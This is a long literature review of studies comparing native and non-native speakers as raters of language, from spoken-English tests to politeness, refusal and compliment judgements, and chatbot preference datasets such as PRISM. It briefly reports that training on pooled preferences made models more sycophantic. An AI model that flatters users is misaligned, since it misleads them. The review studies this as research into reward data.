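In *An investigation into variability of tasks and teacher-judges in second language oral performance assessment*, Kim (2005) asked 12 Canadian and 12 Korean teachers to score ten learners of English on eight spoken tasks, such as describing a graph or congratulating someone. The teachers scored each response from 1 to 4 without a list of criteria. On the log-odds scale of the Rasch model, average severity was 0.58 for the Canadians and 0.51 for the Koreans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kim published an article with the same design in 2009.

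Individual teachers differed far more than the two groups did. Their severity ranged from −0.60 to 1.64. The most lenient teacher, a Canadian, gave an average score of 2.9, and the most severe, a Korean, gave 2.1, but each group had a teacher at or near both extremes. One Canadian and two Koreans scored erratically.

Zhang and Elder (2011), in *Judgments of oral proficiency by non-native and native English speaking teacher raters*, also found that 19 native and 20 non-native teachers were equally severe and about equally consistent. The teachers watched recordings from China's national spoken English test for college students and gave each candidate a single mark from 1 to 5, without the official criteria.

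Bogorevich compared American and Russian teachers in two studies. In the smaller one, *Cognitive Processes of Native and Nonnative Teachers as Raters of L2 Speaking Performance* ("L2" means second language), five teachers from each country scored 12 short recordings. The groups did not differ in severity, but with so few teachers only a very large difference would have been detectable. In the larger one, *Native and Non-Native Raters of L2 Speaking Performance*, 23 North American and 23 Russian teachers scored 75 recordings. The North Americans were slightly stricter, by about a third of a standard deviation. This difference was not statistically significant, but one that small usually wouldn't be in a study of that size.

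In Bogorevich's study, Russian raters were significantly more lenient than North American raters towards Russian speakers, but not towards Arabic or Chinese speakers. This was the only significant result of three such comparisons (p = 0.036), so the evidence is weaker than it looks. A language model has no accent for a rater to recognise, so this kind of leniency probably matters little when raters score its answers.

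Older studies disagree about which group is harsher. *Pragmatic Rating of L2 Refusal* (Alemi and Tajeddin, 2013) reports that Barnwell (1989) found native speakers harsher, while Fayer and Krasinski (1987) found non-native speakers harsher. Barnwell's raters were ordinary native speakers of Spanish, not teachers, and they were judging Spanish. Fayer and Krasinski had native English speakers and Puerto Ricans judge the English of Puerto Rican learners, and the Puerto Ricans were especially harsh on pronunciation. Raters who shared the learners' first language were therefore harsher in the Puerto Rican study but more lenient in Bogorevich's. Bogorevich also lists two studies, from 2009 and 2015, that found no difference between Indian and native raters on the speaking section of the TOEFL.

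Teachers may agree partly because they have similar training and experience. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment*, Kang, Rubin and Kermad (2019) tested people who had never rated before, and the raters' backgrounds and attitudes accounted for about a fifth of the variation in their scores. The strongest predictor was whether the rater was a native speaker, although a little online training greatly reduced such effects among the harshest and most lenient raters. Crowdworkers who compare chatbot answers may be more like these novices than like Kim's teachers.

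Dividing raters into native and non-native can also hide differences between raters with different first languages. Ishikawa (2023) found that raters' first language affected the scores of every group of learners, but found no clear divide between native and non-native raters. Two non-native teams with different first languages could therefore disagree as much as a native team and a non-native team.

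In all these studies, teachers scored speech, and some of what they judged, such as pronunciation, doesn't apply to written answers. Still, the results show that a developer can't assume non-native raters will be harsher or more lenient than native ones.

### The same score for different reasons

Kim also had the teachers write comments explaining their scores. Both groups commented most on language use, which made up 66.5% of the Canadians' comments and 60.2% of the Koreans'. The Koreans wrote more about how students organised and developed their answers (19.0% of comments, against 13.8%). On the task of congratulating someone, the one closest to judging tone, the share of comments about whether the response suited the situation was about 13 percentage points higher for the Koreans than for the Canadians.

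In Zhang and Elder's study, the non-native teachers commented more than the native ones on "linguistic resources", meaning the language a candidate had available. The native teachers wrote more about most other things, such as how candidates interacted and how they got round gaps in their English. In Kim's study, by contrast, the native teachers paid more attention to language, although the categories aren't identical because Kim counted fluency as part of language use. The two studies don't support a general rule that non-native raters concentrate on grammar and native raters on communication.

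In Bogorevich's smaller study, the teachers thought aloud while scoring, which showed how two people could give the same mark for different reasons. When one student said only two sentences, everyone gave the recording the lowest overall score, but two Russian teachers gave it a higher mark for delivery. They wanted to acknowledge its clear pronunciation and knew that this wouldn't change the overall score. Some teachers tried to suppress their sympathy for students, and others tried to overcome negative feelings towards Asian speakers.

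Several of the ten teachers said they were likely to score confident-sounding students higher, because confidence made it easier to overlook mistakes. Chatbot raters with a similar habit would favour answers that are confident but wrong. The teachers were talking about voices, though, and Bogorevich doesn't report whether the Americans or the Russians said this more often.

Written comments are an imperfect guide to how teachers weight criteria, because what a teacher thought worth mentioning may not be what decided the score. Some groups also comment more than others. The Canadian teachers in Kim's study made 2,123 comments and the Korean teachers made 1,172, although the Koreans wrote in Korean. Kim suggests that the Koreans may have been less used to explaining marks, or less confident about judging spoken English. A group that writes less will usually mention fewer criteria, even if it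 notices just as much.

### Refusals

Minoo Alemi and several colleagues in Iran have studied how teachers judge the tone of learners' English. These studies are closer to rating chatbots, because the teachers read short texts and judged whether each suited the situation. In a study of refusals, Iranian students of English wrote what they would say in six situations, and Alemi and Tajeddin chose one reply for each situation. Fifty native English-speaking teachers from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia and 50 Iranian teachers scored the replies from 1 (very unsatisfactory) to 5 (most appropriate) and gave their reasons.

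| What the learner had to refuse | Native average | Iranian average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cleaner's apology for breaking a vase | 2.08 | 3.18 | 1.10 |
| An old friend's suggestion to share a car to work | 2.58 | 3.50 | 0.92 |
| Lunch with a professor | 3.32 | 4.02 | 0.70 |
| Lending notes to a classmate | 2.94 | 3.00 | 0.06 |
| A colleague's invitation to an art gallery | 2.56 | 3.50 | 0.94 |
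| Dinner at an older sister's house | 2.06 | 2.56 | 0.50 |
| All six | 2.59 | 3.29 | 0.70 |

The Iranians were clearly more lenient overall. Alemi and Tajeddin write that the differences on five of the six replies remained significant after correcting for multiple tests, but their figures support only four. The difference on the reply about the sister's dinner (p = 0.013) should also have lost significance. The Iranians disagreed more among themselves on every reply, which may reflect rater noise or a wider range of opinions.

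Alemi and Tajeddin sorted the native teachers' comments into 11 criteria and the Iranians' into six. The native teachers most often mentioned explanation, meaning whether the speaker gave a reason for refusing, while the Iranians most often mentioned politeness. This probably doesn't mean that the Iranians cared more about politeness or less about reasons. Politeness came up 58 times in the native teachers' comments and 57 times in the Iranians', and explanation made up 30% of the native teachers' comments and 28% of the Iranians'. The main difference is that the native teachers made more than twice as many comments (278 against 128) and used the extra ones to raise other points, such as whether the speaker had thanked the other person or whether a phrase was culturally odd.

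The largest gap in scores was for the broken vase. The instructions were to refuse the cleaner's apology, but the learner wrote, "Hey, accidents happen. Don't worry about that. OK?" The native teachers pointed out in all 32 of their comments that this wasn't a refusal, and the Iranian teachers did so in ten of their 13. Yet the Iranians gave the reply an average of 3.18, just above the middle of the scale. Alemi and Tajeddin suggest that the Iranians sympathised with the cleaner. If so, they may have forgiven the reply for ignoring the instructions because it was kind. A rater who did the same with a chatbot might favour a gracious acceptance when the user had asked for a firm refusal.

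Two features of the study could have exaggerated the difference between the groups. Only 50 of the 800 native teachers Alemi and Tajeddin contacted completed the questionnaire, compared with 50 of 106 Iranians. Native teachers who were willing to answer a long survey from strangers may have been unusually conscientious, which could explain both their many comments and their strict scores. The Iranians also seem to have written their comments in English, a second language, which could have made the comments shorter and vaguer, since "Be more polite" is easier to write than a precise objection. But language is unlikely to be the only reason they commented less, because the Koreans in Kim's study also made about half as many comments as the native teachers, even though they wrote in their first language.

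The learners also spoke Persian, like most Iranians. An Iranian teacher may recognise an odd phrase as a normal Persian one and judge what the learner meant by it, while a native English speaker sees only the odd phrase. In the reply to the professor, the learner asked, "Can I bother you some other time?" The native teachers saw "bother" as a cultural problem, and nearly half of their comments on this reply were about cultural problems. A chatbot rarely makes such mistakes, so this source of disagreement should mostly disappear when raters judge chatbot replies.

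Alemi and Tajeddin treat the native teachers' scores as the standard and conclude that the Iranian teachers overrated the refusals and need training. That standard makes sense for preparing learners to talk to Americans or Australians, but it makes less sense for a chatbot with users around the world, many of whom may share the Iranian teachers' idea of a good refusal.

### A warm excuse and a blunt truth

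One of the refusals was dishonest. The speaker preferred to drive alone but told the old friend, "I'd love to but I can't. You are dear to me." Eight of the native teachers' comments mentioned dishonesty, five of them about this reply. One teacher wrote that "being more honest with your reasons" would have been easier for the friend to accept. None of the Iranians' comments mentioned dishonesty.

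This is the most striking result about deception, but it rests on very few comments. If the eight comments had been spread at random over all 406, there is about a 5% chance that they would all have come from native teachers. For the five comments about the shared car, the chance is about 17%. Even among the native teachers, at most one in ten objected to the lie. They asked for an explanation in far more of their comments on this reply (28 out of 49).

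The scores don't suggest that the Iranians were especially tolerant of lies either. They scored the false excuse 0.92 points higher than the native teachers did, but they also scored the refusal of the gallery invitation 0.94 points higher. In that refusal, the learner claimed to have other things to do, and nothing in the situation indicated that this was untrue.

The learner who was asked for notes, by contrast, was honest and rude, replying "Actually I need the notes myself" and then asking why the classmate didn't try coming to class regularly. About 60% of each group's comments on this reply were about politeness, and the two groups gave it almost the same score. That score was low for the Iranians, who were more lenient about everything else.

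As a result, the native teachers scored the blunt truth above the warm excuse (2.94 against 2.58), while the Iranians did the reverse (3.00 against 3.50). If both groups had produced preference data, a reward model trained on the native teachers' choices might have favoured the blunt truth, and one trained on the Iranians' choices might have favoured the warm excuse.

That would be a serious difference, but the evidence for it is slight. The replies belong to different situations, so nobody compared them directly. Six replies make 15 possible pairs, and the two groups will rank some of those pairs in opposite orders for reasons unrelated to honesty. The native teachers' comments suggest they may have marked the warm excuse down mainly because it gave no reason. An experiment on this question would present a polite lie and a blunt truth as answers to the same request.

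### Requests and the limits of the pattern

*Native and Non-native Teachers' Pragmatic Criteria for Rating Request Speech Act* (Alemi and Khanlarzadeh, 2017) compared how 50 American and 50 Iranian teachers scored six requests, which learners had produced after watching clips from American films and TV series. For each request, the teachers read a description of the situation and one learner's answer. The Iranian teachers were not harder on rude requests than the Americans, though they should have been if they had simply cared more about politeness.

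This time the Iranians were harsher. They gave lower scores to four of the six requests, and the overall difference was significant (p = 0.004). They were particularly hard on polite requests. "I was wondering if I could borrow your book", addressed to a close friend, got 4.58 from the Americans and 3.74 from the Iranians. Half of the Iranians' comments on it concerned formality and social status, so some Iranians may have found it too formal for a friend.

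Two requests were openly rude. In one, a language school manager asked a fast-talking teacher, "Are you in hurry or something?" In the other, a student in a library told another to turn off a phone and hurry up. The Americans gave these two an average of 1.85 and the Iranians 1.95. For three clearly polite requests (to the friend, to a manager playing loud music and to a shop assistant), the Americans' average was 4.38 and the Iranians' 3.59. The gap between polite and rude requests was therefore about 2.5 points for the Americans and 1.6 for the Iranians, which suggests that the Americans gave politeness more weight.

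A third study, Alemi and Rezanejad's *Native and Non-native English Teachers' Rating Criteria and Variation in the Assessment* (2014), dealt with compliments. All three studies used similar methods to compare native teachers with Iranian ones, but their results differ considerably.

| | Refusals | Compliments | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, native teachers | 2.59 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Average score, Iranian teachers | 3.29 | 3.23 | 3.04 |
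| Most common reason, native teachers | Explanation | Strategy | Politeness |
| Most common reason, Iranian teachers | Politeness | Politeness | Formality and status |
| Comments on honesty or sincerity, native teachers | 2.9% | 8.2% | No such category |
| Comments on honesty or sincerity, Iranian teachers | 0% | 8.9% | No such category |

"Strategy" covers how the speaker built the compliment, such as whether it was relevant and what came first. The averages for requests come from the scores of the six items.

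The Iranians were more lenient about refusals, about equally severe on compliments and stricter about requests. Culture could explain some of this. To explain the refusal results, Alemi and Tajeddin cite a 2007 comparison in which Americans who refused something tried to solve the practical problem, while Chinese participants tried to restore the relationship. Such expectations may well differ between refusals, compliments and requests.

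The choice of texts could also explain it. Each study used only six or seven replies, which the researchers selected because they varied in quality or showed typical mistakes. A hundred raters give a fairly precise average for those replies, but they reveal little about refusals or requests in general. If Alemi and Tajeddin had left out the reply about the vase and included another rude one, the gap between the groups would probably have been smaller. Preference datasets avoid this problem because they contain thousands of different answers, but few record the rater's first language.

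### Native teachers disagree too

Native speakers can also differ from one another in how they judge learners' language. Taguchi (2011), in *Rater variation in the assessment of speech acts*, examined how four native speakers judged requests and opinions by 48 Japanese students. One rater was African American, one was Asian American and two were Australian. They scored each item for appropriateness on a five-point scale, then explained their decisions on 64 items in interviews. Their ideas of what was socially appropriate only partly overlapped. According to Alemi and Khanlarzadeh's summary, some focused on the wording and others on matters beyond it, and they were sensitive to different kinds of error.

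Four people are too few to establish how American and Australian norms differ, but a larger study also found disagreement. In *Criteria and Bias in Native English Teachers' Assessment of L2 Pragmatic Appropriacy* (Tajeddin and Alemi, 2014), 51 native teachers from five English-speaking countries scored six apologies. Their reasons fell into five main categories: whether the speaker apologised, explained what had happened, offered to put it right, promised to do better, and was polite. Some teachers scored more harshly than others, and Tajeddin and Alemi concluded that the native speaker as a benchmark for this kind of judgement is a myth.

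None of the five categories was sincerity, even though apologies can be insincere. Native teachers evidently don't always mention honesty when they judge how someone handles a social situation. This is another reason not to read too much into the Iranians' silence about it in the study of refusals.

Nationality may account for some of the disagreement. Bogorevich describes a 2005 study by Chalhoub-Deville and Wigglesworth in which raters from four English-speaking countries scored spoken English. The Americans were the most lenient and the British the most severe, with the Canadians and Australians in between. Alemi and Tajeddin likewise expected that their native teachers would have agreed more if they had all come from one country. Even if a developer hires only native speakers, a team from London may make different choices from one from Chicago.

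### Compliments and flattery

Alemi and Rezanejad's study of compliments is the most relevant to sycophancy, because the teachers judged praise. In it, 60 American and 60 Iranian teachers scored seven compliments written by upper-intermediate Iranian learners. The average scores of 3.35 and 3.23 did not differ significantly (p = 0.12).

Teachers in both groups named sincerity as a reason for their scores. Alemi and Rezanejad define it as being candid, without any sign of "flattery and sycophancy". It made up 8.2% of the Americans' comments (about 33) and 8.9% of the Iranians' (about 26). A different group of Iranians had judged the refusals, but they also taught English in Iran and had similar qualifications. The refusals are therefore not enough to conclude that Iranian teachers don't care whether people mean what they say. They may regard an invented excuse as good manners but insincere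 praise as a fault.

Concern for the other person's feelings accounted for 13.1% of the Americans' comments but was not a category in the Iranians'. The Iranians mentioned politeness more often (22.5% of comments, against 12.6%). A teacher who writes "this is rude" and one who writes "this would hurt him" may have the same objection. Together, the two categories account for 25.8% of the American comments and 22.5% of the Iranian ones, so part of the apparent difference may come from how the teachers worded their comments and how the researchers sorted them.

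Although the average scores were similar, the groups disagreed about individual compliments. Learners had to play a professor complimenting a student who always dressed professionally, and one wrote, "You are the best student that I've ever had." The Americans gave this 1.78 and the Iranians 2.77. The Iranian raters may have been more tolerant of flattery, but the compliment also doesn't mention the student's clothes, and some teachers may have marked it down for that reason alone. As with the broken vase, the Iranians were about a point more generous to a reply that was kind but missed the point.

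Another learner praised a stranger at a swimming pool for moving through the water "like a fish with beautiful synchronization" and wished to swim as perfectly. The Americans scored this compliment higher (3.10) than the Iranians did (2.33). Its grammatical mistakes may have bothered the Iranians more. But it is at least as effusive as the compliment to the student, which the Iranians scored higher, so the study does not consistently show that either group was more receptive to exaggerated praise.

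Two groups of raters can have equal average scores and still rank the same items differently. Of these two compliments, the Americans scored the praise of the swimmer well above the praise of the student, while the Iranians scored the praise of the student higher. A developer who looked only at overall severity would find the two groups interchangeable, but their comparisons could still train a reward model toward opposite preferences.

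The study can't show whether non-native raters would reward a sycophantic chatbot, because in most of the situations the praise was deserved. The professor's article was outstanding, the views were beautiful and the younger brother had got an A. A compliment was the correct response, and the teachers only had to decide whether the learner had worded it well. A sycophantic answer may be perfectly worded but praise a dull novel or agree with a user's false belief. To notice this, a rater has to compare the answer with the facts, which none of the seven situations required.

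The teachers were also marking learners' English, which encourages attention to phrasing, and they had done it professionally. A crowdworker comparing two fluent answers about a novel has a different task and usually less time. To adapt the study, researchers could make the professor's article a poor one, let raters read it, and ask them to choose between an accurate criticism and a graceful compliment.

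## Annotation studies that record raters' language background

The people who rate chatbot answers are often crowdworkers, as are many of the annotators who label text for language datasets. A few of these datasets record annotators' first language or level of English. In one, second-language speakers agreed somewhat less about politeness in English than in their first language. In another, learners labelled simpler features of a text nearly as accurately as native speakers did. No published study appears to have compared how native and non-native speakers rate the helpfulness of a chatbot's answers, although data that would allow a first comparison came out in 2024.

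### Politeness in a first and a second language

In *TyDIP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) asked bilingual crowdworkers to rate the politeness of requests between Wikipedia editors, such as asking someone to explain a puzzling edit, in both English and their first language. In each task, a worker scored five English requests and 15 in their first language, from −3 (very impolite) to 3 (very polite). Srinivasan and Choi measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two people put the requests in the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated.

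| Workers' first language | Agreement in English | Agreement in first language | Match with earlier English scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Spanish | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Hungarian | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Hindi | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| French | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Russian | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Vietnamese | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Afrikaans | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
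| Tamil | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The last column compares the workers' English scores with averages from a 2013 study, in which five other annotators had scored each request.

Agreement averaged 0.46 in the raters' first language and 0.36 in English. Srinivasan and Choi write that it was higher in the first language for all nine groups, but their figures show higher agreement in English for Tamil speakers and hardly any difference for Afrikaans or Vietnamese speakers. The Korean and Spanish groups account for more than half of the total gap. Many Tamil and Afrikaans speakers use English from an early age, which might explain their results, but the Vietnamese speakers are less likely to have done so.

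About half of the average gap could come from the length of the lists. Rank correlations tend to be lower for short lists, even when raters agree equally well. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, pairs of raters whose correlations average 0.46 on lists of 15 would average about 0.41 on lists of five.

The rest of the gap may not be due to language either. The English requests were different texts, and if they were closer together in politeness, they would have been harder to rank. They also came first in every task, when workers were still getting used to the scale. Srinivasan and Choi also removed workers whose scores for requests in their first language were far from those of a computer model trained on the 2013 English data. This probably raised agreement in the first language more than in English.

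Even if the whole gap were real, a few extra raters could correct it if it came from random error. By a standard formula for the reliability of averages, four or five people judging each English request would be as reliable as three people judging in their first language. But extra raters would not correct a shared misunderstanding of English politeness.

Testing whether the bilingual workers differed from native English speakers in a shared way would require comparing both groups on the same requests. Srinivasan and Choi did not recruit a native group, so the 2013 scores are the nearest substitute. One worker's scores correlated at about 0.25 with those of a single 2013 annotator, compared with 0.36 between two workers who shared a first language. The workers may have had a common idea of politeness that the earlier annotators lacked, or the earlier annotators may have been less consistent.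 The earlier annotators' agreement with one another on these requests would help to show which explanation is right.

Correlation with the 2013 averages was similar for all nine groups, from 0.40 to 0.52, which suggests that no group had a radically different idea of what is polite in English. However, correlation doesn't show whether some groups rated more harshly than others. The screening may also have removed people with unusual ideas of politeness, because they had to agree with a model trained on data from English annotators.

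The same screening weakens another result suggesting that politeness is similar across languages. The model trained on English labels distinguished the politest quarter of requests from the least polite quarter 81% of the time on average in the other languages, compared with 89% in English. But the scores treated as correct came from raters who had passed the screening by agreeing with that model on a handful of clear cases.

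### Age, race and education

Native and non-native raters usually differ in other ways too, and some of these differences affect politeness ratings. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes POPQUORN, a dataset annotated by Americans recruited to match the national population in sex, age and race. In one of its four tasks, 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails on a scale of 1 to 5. Some were original emails from the energy company Enron, and others were versions that different participants had rewritten to sound more polite.

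Pei and Jurgens used a regression to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Compared with Asian participants, Black participants rated the same emails 0.19 points higher and White participants rated them 0.06 points higher. People with a college degree rated emails 0.15 points lower than people who had only finished high school, and women rated them 0.04 points lower than men. The regression did not include first language, although Pei and Jurgens mention the TyDIP result as evidence that first language affects agreement.

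These effects are small compared with the effect of rewriting an email, which raised its average rating from 2.8 to 3.6. They are also smaller than the 0.7-point difference between native and Iranian teachers in the study of refusals. Some may be due to chance. Each participant rated about 50 emails, but the regression allowed only for differences between emails, not for some participants being stricter than others, so its results look more certain than they are. For example, the estimates for age follow no steady trend. Compared with people aged 18 to 25, those aged 25 to 29 gave ratings 0.29 points higher, those aged 30 to 34 only 0.08 higher, and those aged 45 to 49 0.30 higher. A few lenient raters in some age groups seem a likelier explanation than a real effect of age.

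Even so, the education result shows how differences in education could distort a comparison of native and non-native raters. Suppose a developer's non-native raters all have degrees and most of its native raters don't. If the POPQUORN estimate is right, the non-native raters would score emails slightly lower even if their first language made no difference, and someone who ignored education would mistake this for an effect of language. Race is also a poor substitute for first language, because many Asian and Hispanic Americans are native speakers of English.

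A uniform difference of this kind would cancel out if people compared two emails instead of scoring them. The regression estimates only how much higher or lower each group's ratings were overall, so it can't show whether the groups would have ranked the emails differently. To find that out, Pei and Jurgens would have had to test whether features of an email, such as an apology or a direct order, affected some groups more than others.

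Differences in group size can also distort comparisons between groups. In another POPQUORN task, people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, and White participants' average scores correlated more strongly with an earlier set of labels (0.66) than Black or Asian participants' did (about 0.4). Pei and Jurgens take this as a sign that the earlier annotators were mostly White, but group size could also contribute to the gap. A representative American sample contains far more White people, and an average of many ratings tends to match other scores better because it contains less random error. A study with 200 native and 20 non-native raters would have the same problem unless it compared equal numbers of each.

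### Learners on tasks with a right answer

The best evidence that second-language speakers can annotate well comes from Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Annotation*. They recruited 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian, at basic, intermediate and advanced levels, and gave them four tasks:

- decide whether a review is positive or negative;
- decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither;
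- mark the names of people, places and other entities;
- find the answer to a question in a passage.

Some learners could use a dictionary, and others saw a machine translation of each text. Native speakers got 8.53 out of 10 questions right, learners with a dictionary 7.72, and learners with a translation 7.31. The learners also took over two minutes longer per ten questions. Intermediate and advanced learners did about equally well on easy and hard questions, while basic learners tended to get the more complex ones wrong.

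Yoo and colleagues then took a majority vote among three people. The learners' votes were wrong on 21.5 of 120 questions on average, and the native speakers' votes on 19. Individually, the learners had made about 70% more errors than the native speakers, so voting removed most of the difference, as we would expect if the learners' extra errors were mostly random. Some of the remaining answers were counted as errors only because the official answer was unreliable or the question had more than one reasonable answer.

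These tasks depend little on subtle tone. Finding names involves almost no judgement of tone, and the reading questions are about facts. The inference task even penalises some of the skills a rater needs, because annotators have to say what definitely follows from a sentence. Someone who infers from "some of the chapters work well" that others don't would be marked wrong. Judging whether a review is positive comes closest to judging tone, since reviewers can be sarcastic or use faint praise, but there are only two options and most reviewers make their opinion obvious. When learners failed on the reading task, culturally specific expressions were one of the main reasons, and these also caused trouble in the studies of implicature.

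Yoo and colleagues also trained language models on each group's labels, but they had too few real labels, so they generated 10,000 artificial ones with the same pattern of right and wrong answers for each category. For English reviews, the model based on learners' labels was right 89.1% of the time, and the one based on native speakers' labels 87.6%. The artificial errors fell on reviews at random, whereas real learners might all misread the same sarcastic reviews, and a model could learn that mistake. The test therefore shows only that a model can tolerate learners' errors when they are random.

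In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets of human feedback on language models and found that inconsistency pushed ratings in particular directions rather than just adding random error. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The study was about consistency, not language, but if weaker readers are less consistent, including or excluding them could change a dataset's verdicts as well as its level of noise.

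Asking annotators for reasons can help show whether they misread a text. The annotators for *In the Eye of the Beholder*, mostly fluent second-language speakers, explained every answer in a sentence. At least four of the five agreed on 173 of the 225 text questions. When they disagreed, English was often not the problem. Given a description of a dog playing with a football, two annotators said it followed that the dog was happy, and three said it didn't. Their explanations show that they all understood the sentence but disagreed about whether anyone can tell how a dog feels.

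The annotators were also fairly confident when they disagreed, averaging 4.67 out of 6 on questions that split them three to two. A developer therefore can't assume that raters who misunderstand an answer will say they are unsure. The study had no group of native speakers, so it can't show whether native speakers would have disagreed less or for different reasons. Its researchers suggest making that comparison in future work.

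### Ratings of chatbot answers

PRISM, the 1,500-person dataset by Kirk and colleagues, comes closest to the data needed to answer this question. Participants wrote their own prompts and received up to four answers from different models. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and then continued the conversation with the model they had scored highest. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants received no guidelines about what makes an answer good, so their scores should reflect their own priorities more than ratings from a company's trained team would.

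After each conversation, participants also rated their preferred model on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and fluency, and said how much each had influenced their choice. PRISM therefore contains both helpfulness ratings and each person's description of their English. No published analysis seems to have connected the two. Kirk and colleagues examined whether gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion affected the topics people raised, but left out English proficiency.

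Participants' preferences among models also varied by region. Mistral-7b, a small French model, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and one of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. These differences could partly reflect language, but region is a poor guide to language background, and rankings from samples of 100 people varied a great deal by chance. The models' answers also depended on what people asked.

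A follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), could allow a better comparison. It invited 530 of the participants back two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model, the second was the same model trained on the pooled PRISM preferences, the third was also trained on each participant's own preferences, and the fourth was given a description of the participant. Participants preferred the two models trained on PRISM preferences, but adding individual preferences helped little.

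This suggests that participants' shared tastes mattered more than their differences, including any that came from language. The evidence is weak because the original study collected only about 46 scores per person, which may be too few to learn someone's taste. Training on PRISM preferences also made the models more sycophantic, but the ratings came from both native and non-native speakers, so the result doesn't show whether one group rewarded flattery more. Researchers could test this by training a separate model on each group's ratings and comparing how sycophantic the models become.

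Other preference datasets are less suitable. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) includes answers in several languages and had three to five people judge each pair. But comparing its Korean and English judgements, for example, would mean comparing different answers as well as different people. Its overall preference is also the average of the three scores that agree most, so if only two of five raters noticed that an answer was misleading, the average would leave them out. *MENLO* covers style and helpfulness, but it was designed to measure how closely answers resemble a native speaker's, not to have native speakers and learners judge the same English text.

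Some studies include non-native speakers but no native speakers for comparison. In *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026), 25 Korean speakers with English as a second language chose which answers would suit an imagined user. When the user had limited command of a second language, 81% of the participants' choices met the researchers' criterion, compared with 61% when the user had native command. The participants may have found less fluent users' needs easier to judge because they had been learners themselves, but native speakers might have shown the same pattern. Reusens and colleagues recorded the language background of both native and non-native speakers, but their participants wrote prompts instead of rating answers.

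### How to analyse the PRISM ratings

Comparing average scores would confuse preferences with severity. Since each person scored up to four answers to the same prompt, a better analysis would turn these scores into comparisons. It would then test whether language background changes how much particular qualities of an answer count:

log-odds of preferring A to B = sum over all qualities of (w + v × N) × (amount in A − amount in B)

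People who don't know who rated the answers would measure qualities such as accuracy, warmth, hedging, flattery and length. N is 0 for a native speaker and 1 for a non-native speaker. For each quality, w is its weight for native speakers, and v is how much that weight changes for non-native speakers. If v is zero for every quality, this analysis provides no evidence that the groups' preferences differ.

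Comparing the pattern of weights between native and non-native speakers would help to separate rater noise from criterion weighting. Suppose native speakers give honesty a weight of 1 and politeness a weight of 0.5. If non-native speakers had the same priorities but were half as sensitive to them, their weights would be 0.5 and 0.25, so honesty would still count twice as much as politeness. If they cared more about politeness, their weights might be 0.5 and 1, which would reverse some of their choices. Weights alone can't distinguish this greater concern for politeness from a reading difference, but the comments participants wrote after each conversation, averaging 29 words, might show what they had noticed.

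The analysis would also have to account for age, education and country. Adding them as ordinary variables would have no effect, because a person's age is the same for both answers and cancels out, as severity does. Each variable would have to be able to change the weights, as N does. Education needs particular care because PRISM's participants are more educated than the general population.

Country would be the hardest factor to separate from language. PRISM has large samples from Britain and the United States, where most people grow up speaking English, and smaller ones from countries where most people don't. If the groups differed, different attitudes to advice in those countries could be the reason. The most useful participants would be native and non-native speakers who live in the same country. PRISM records both country of birth and country of residence, so researchers could also separate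 immigrants, whether recent or long-settled, from people born there. But immigrants may differ from people who stayed in their home countries, so even this comparison wouldn't isolate language completely.

Participants also chose their own prompts, which makes native and non-native speakers harder to compare. Non-native speakers may ask about different subjects, and someone asking for emotional support will probably value warmth more than someone asking for a recipe. The analysis could let the weights vary by topic. It could also focus on questions that many people asked, such as "Does God exist?", though the models' answers would still vary. Showing both groups the same pairs of answers would solve the problem, but that would require a new experiment.

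Small effects would be hard to detect. Kirk and colleagues found that features such as length, formatting and refusals to answer explained only 6% of the variation in PRISM scores. A single person's ratings also tend to resemble one another, so thousands of comparisons from a few hundred people provide less information than their number suggests. The analysis should treat each person's comparisons as related, as Kirk and colleagues did in their study of topics.

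Even a careful analysis would reveal little about people with weak English, because PRISM required participants to be fluent. About 405 participants called themselves "fluent", and only about 45 chose "intermediate" or "basic", so an estimate for the smaller group would have a margin of error about three times as wide. Those 45 are also unusual because they passed a filter for fluent speakers and then rated their English below fluent. They may have been modest in their ratings or overstated their English to get the work.

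PRISM's raters are all fluent in English, so it leaves out the people most likely to misread an answer. If it showed no difference between native and non-native raters, that would be useful to a developer that hires only fluent raters, but it wouldn't show that fluency is unnecessary. Most of the other studies have the same limitation. Srinivasan and Choi tested their workers' language skills, and the annotators in *In the Eye of the Beholder* described themselves as good readers of English. But Yoo and colleagues deliberately included basic learners, who had the most trouble with difficult texts.

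## Traces of annotators' English in released models

Developers seldom publish who rated their models, so some researchers have looked for traces of raters' English in the models' wording, which anyone can study. In the most direct test, one of Meta's models became slightly closer to Nigerian English, relative to American English, during the stage of training that involves raters, while a later model did the opposite. The difference is tiny and has several possible causes. Even if raters caused it, people who write differently may still judge flattery and deception alike.

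### A natural experiment with Llama

In March 2024, workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan lost access to Remotasks, an annotation platform run by the data company Scale AI. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, used the closure as a natural experiment, comparing Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, with Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. If Nigerian annotators helped to train only the earlier model, Nigerian writing habits might appear only in that model. Chooi left out Llama 3, which came out six weeks after the closure, because Nigerians could still have worked on it.

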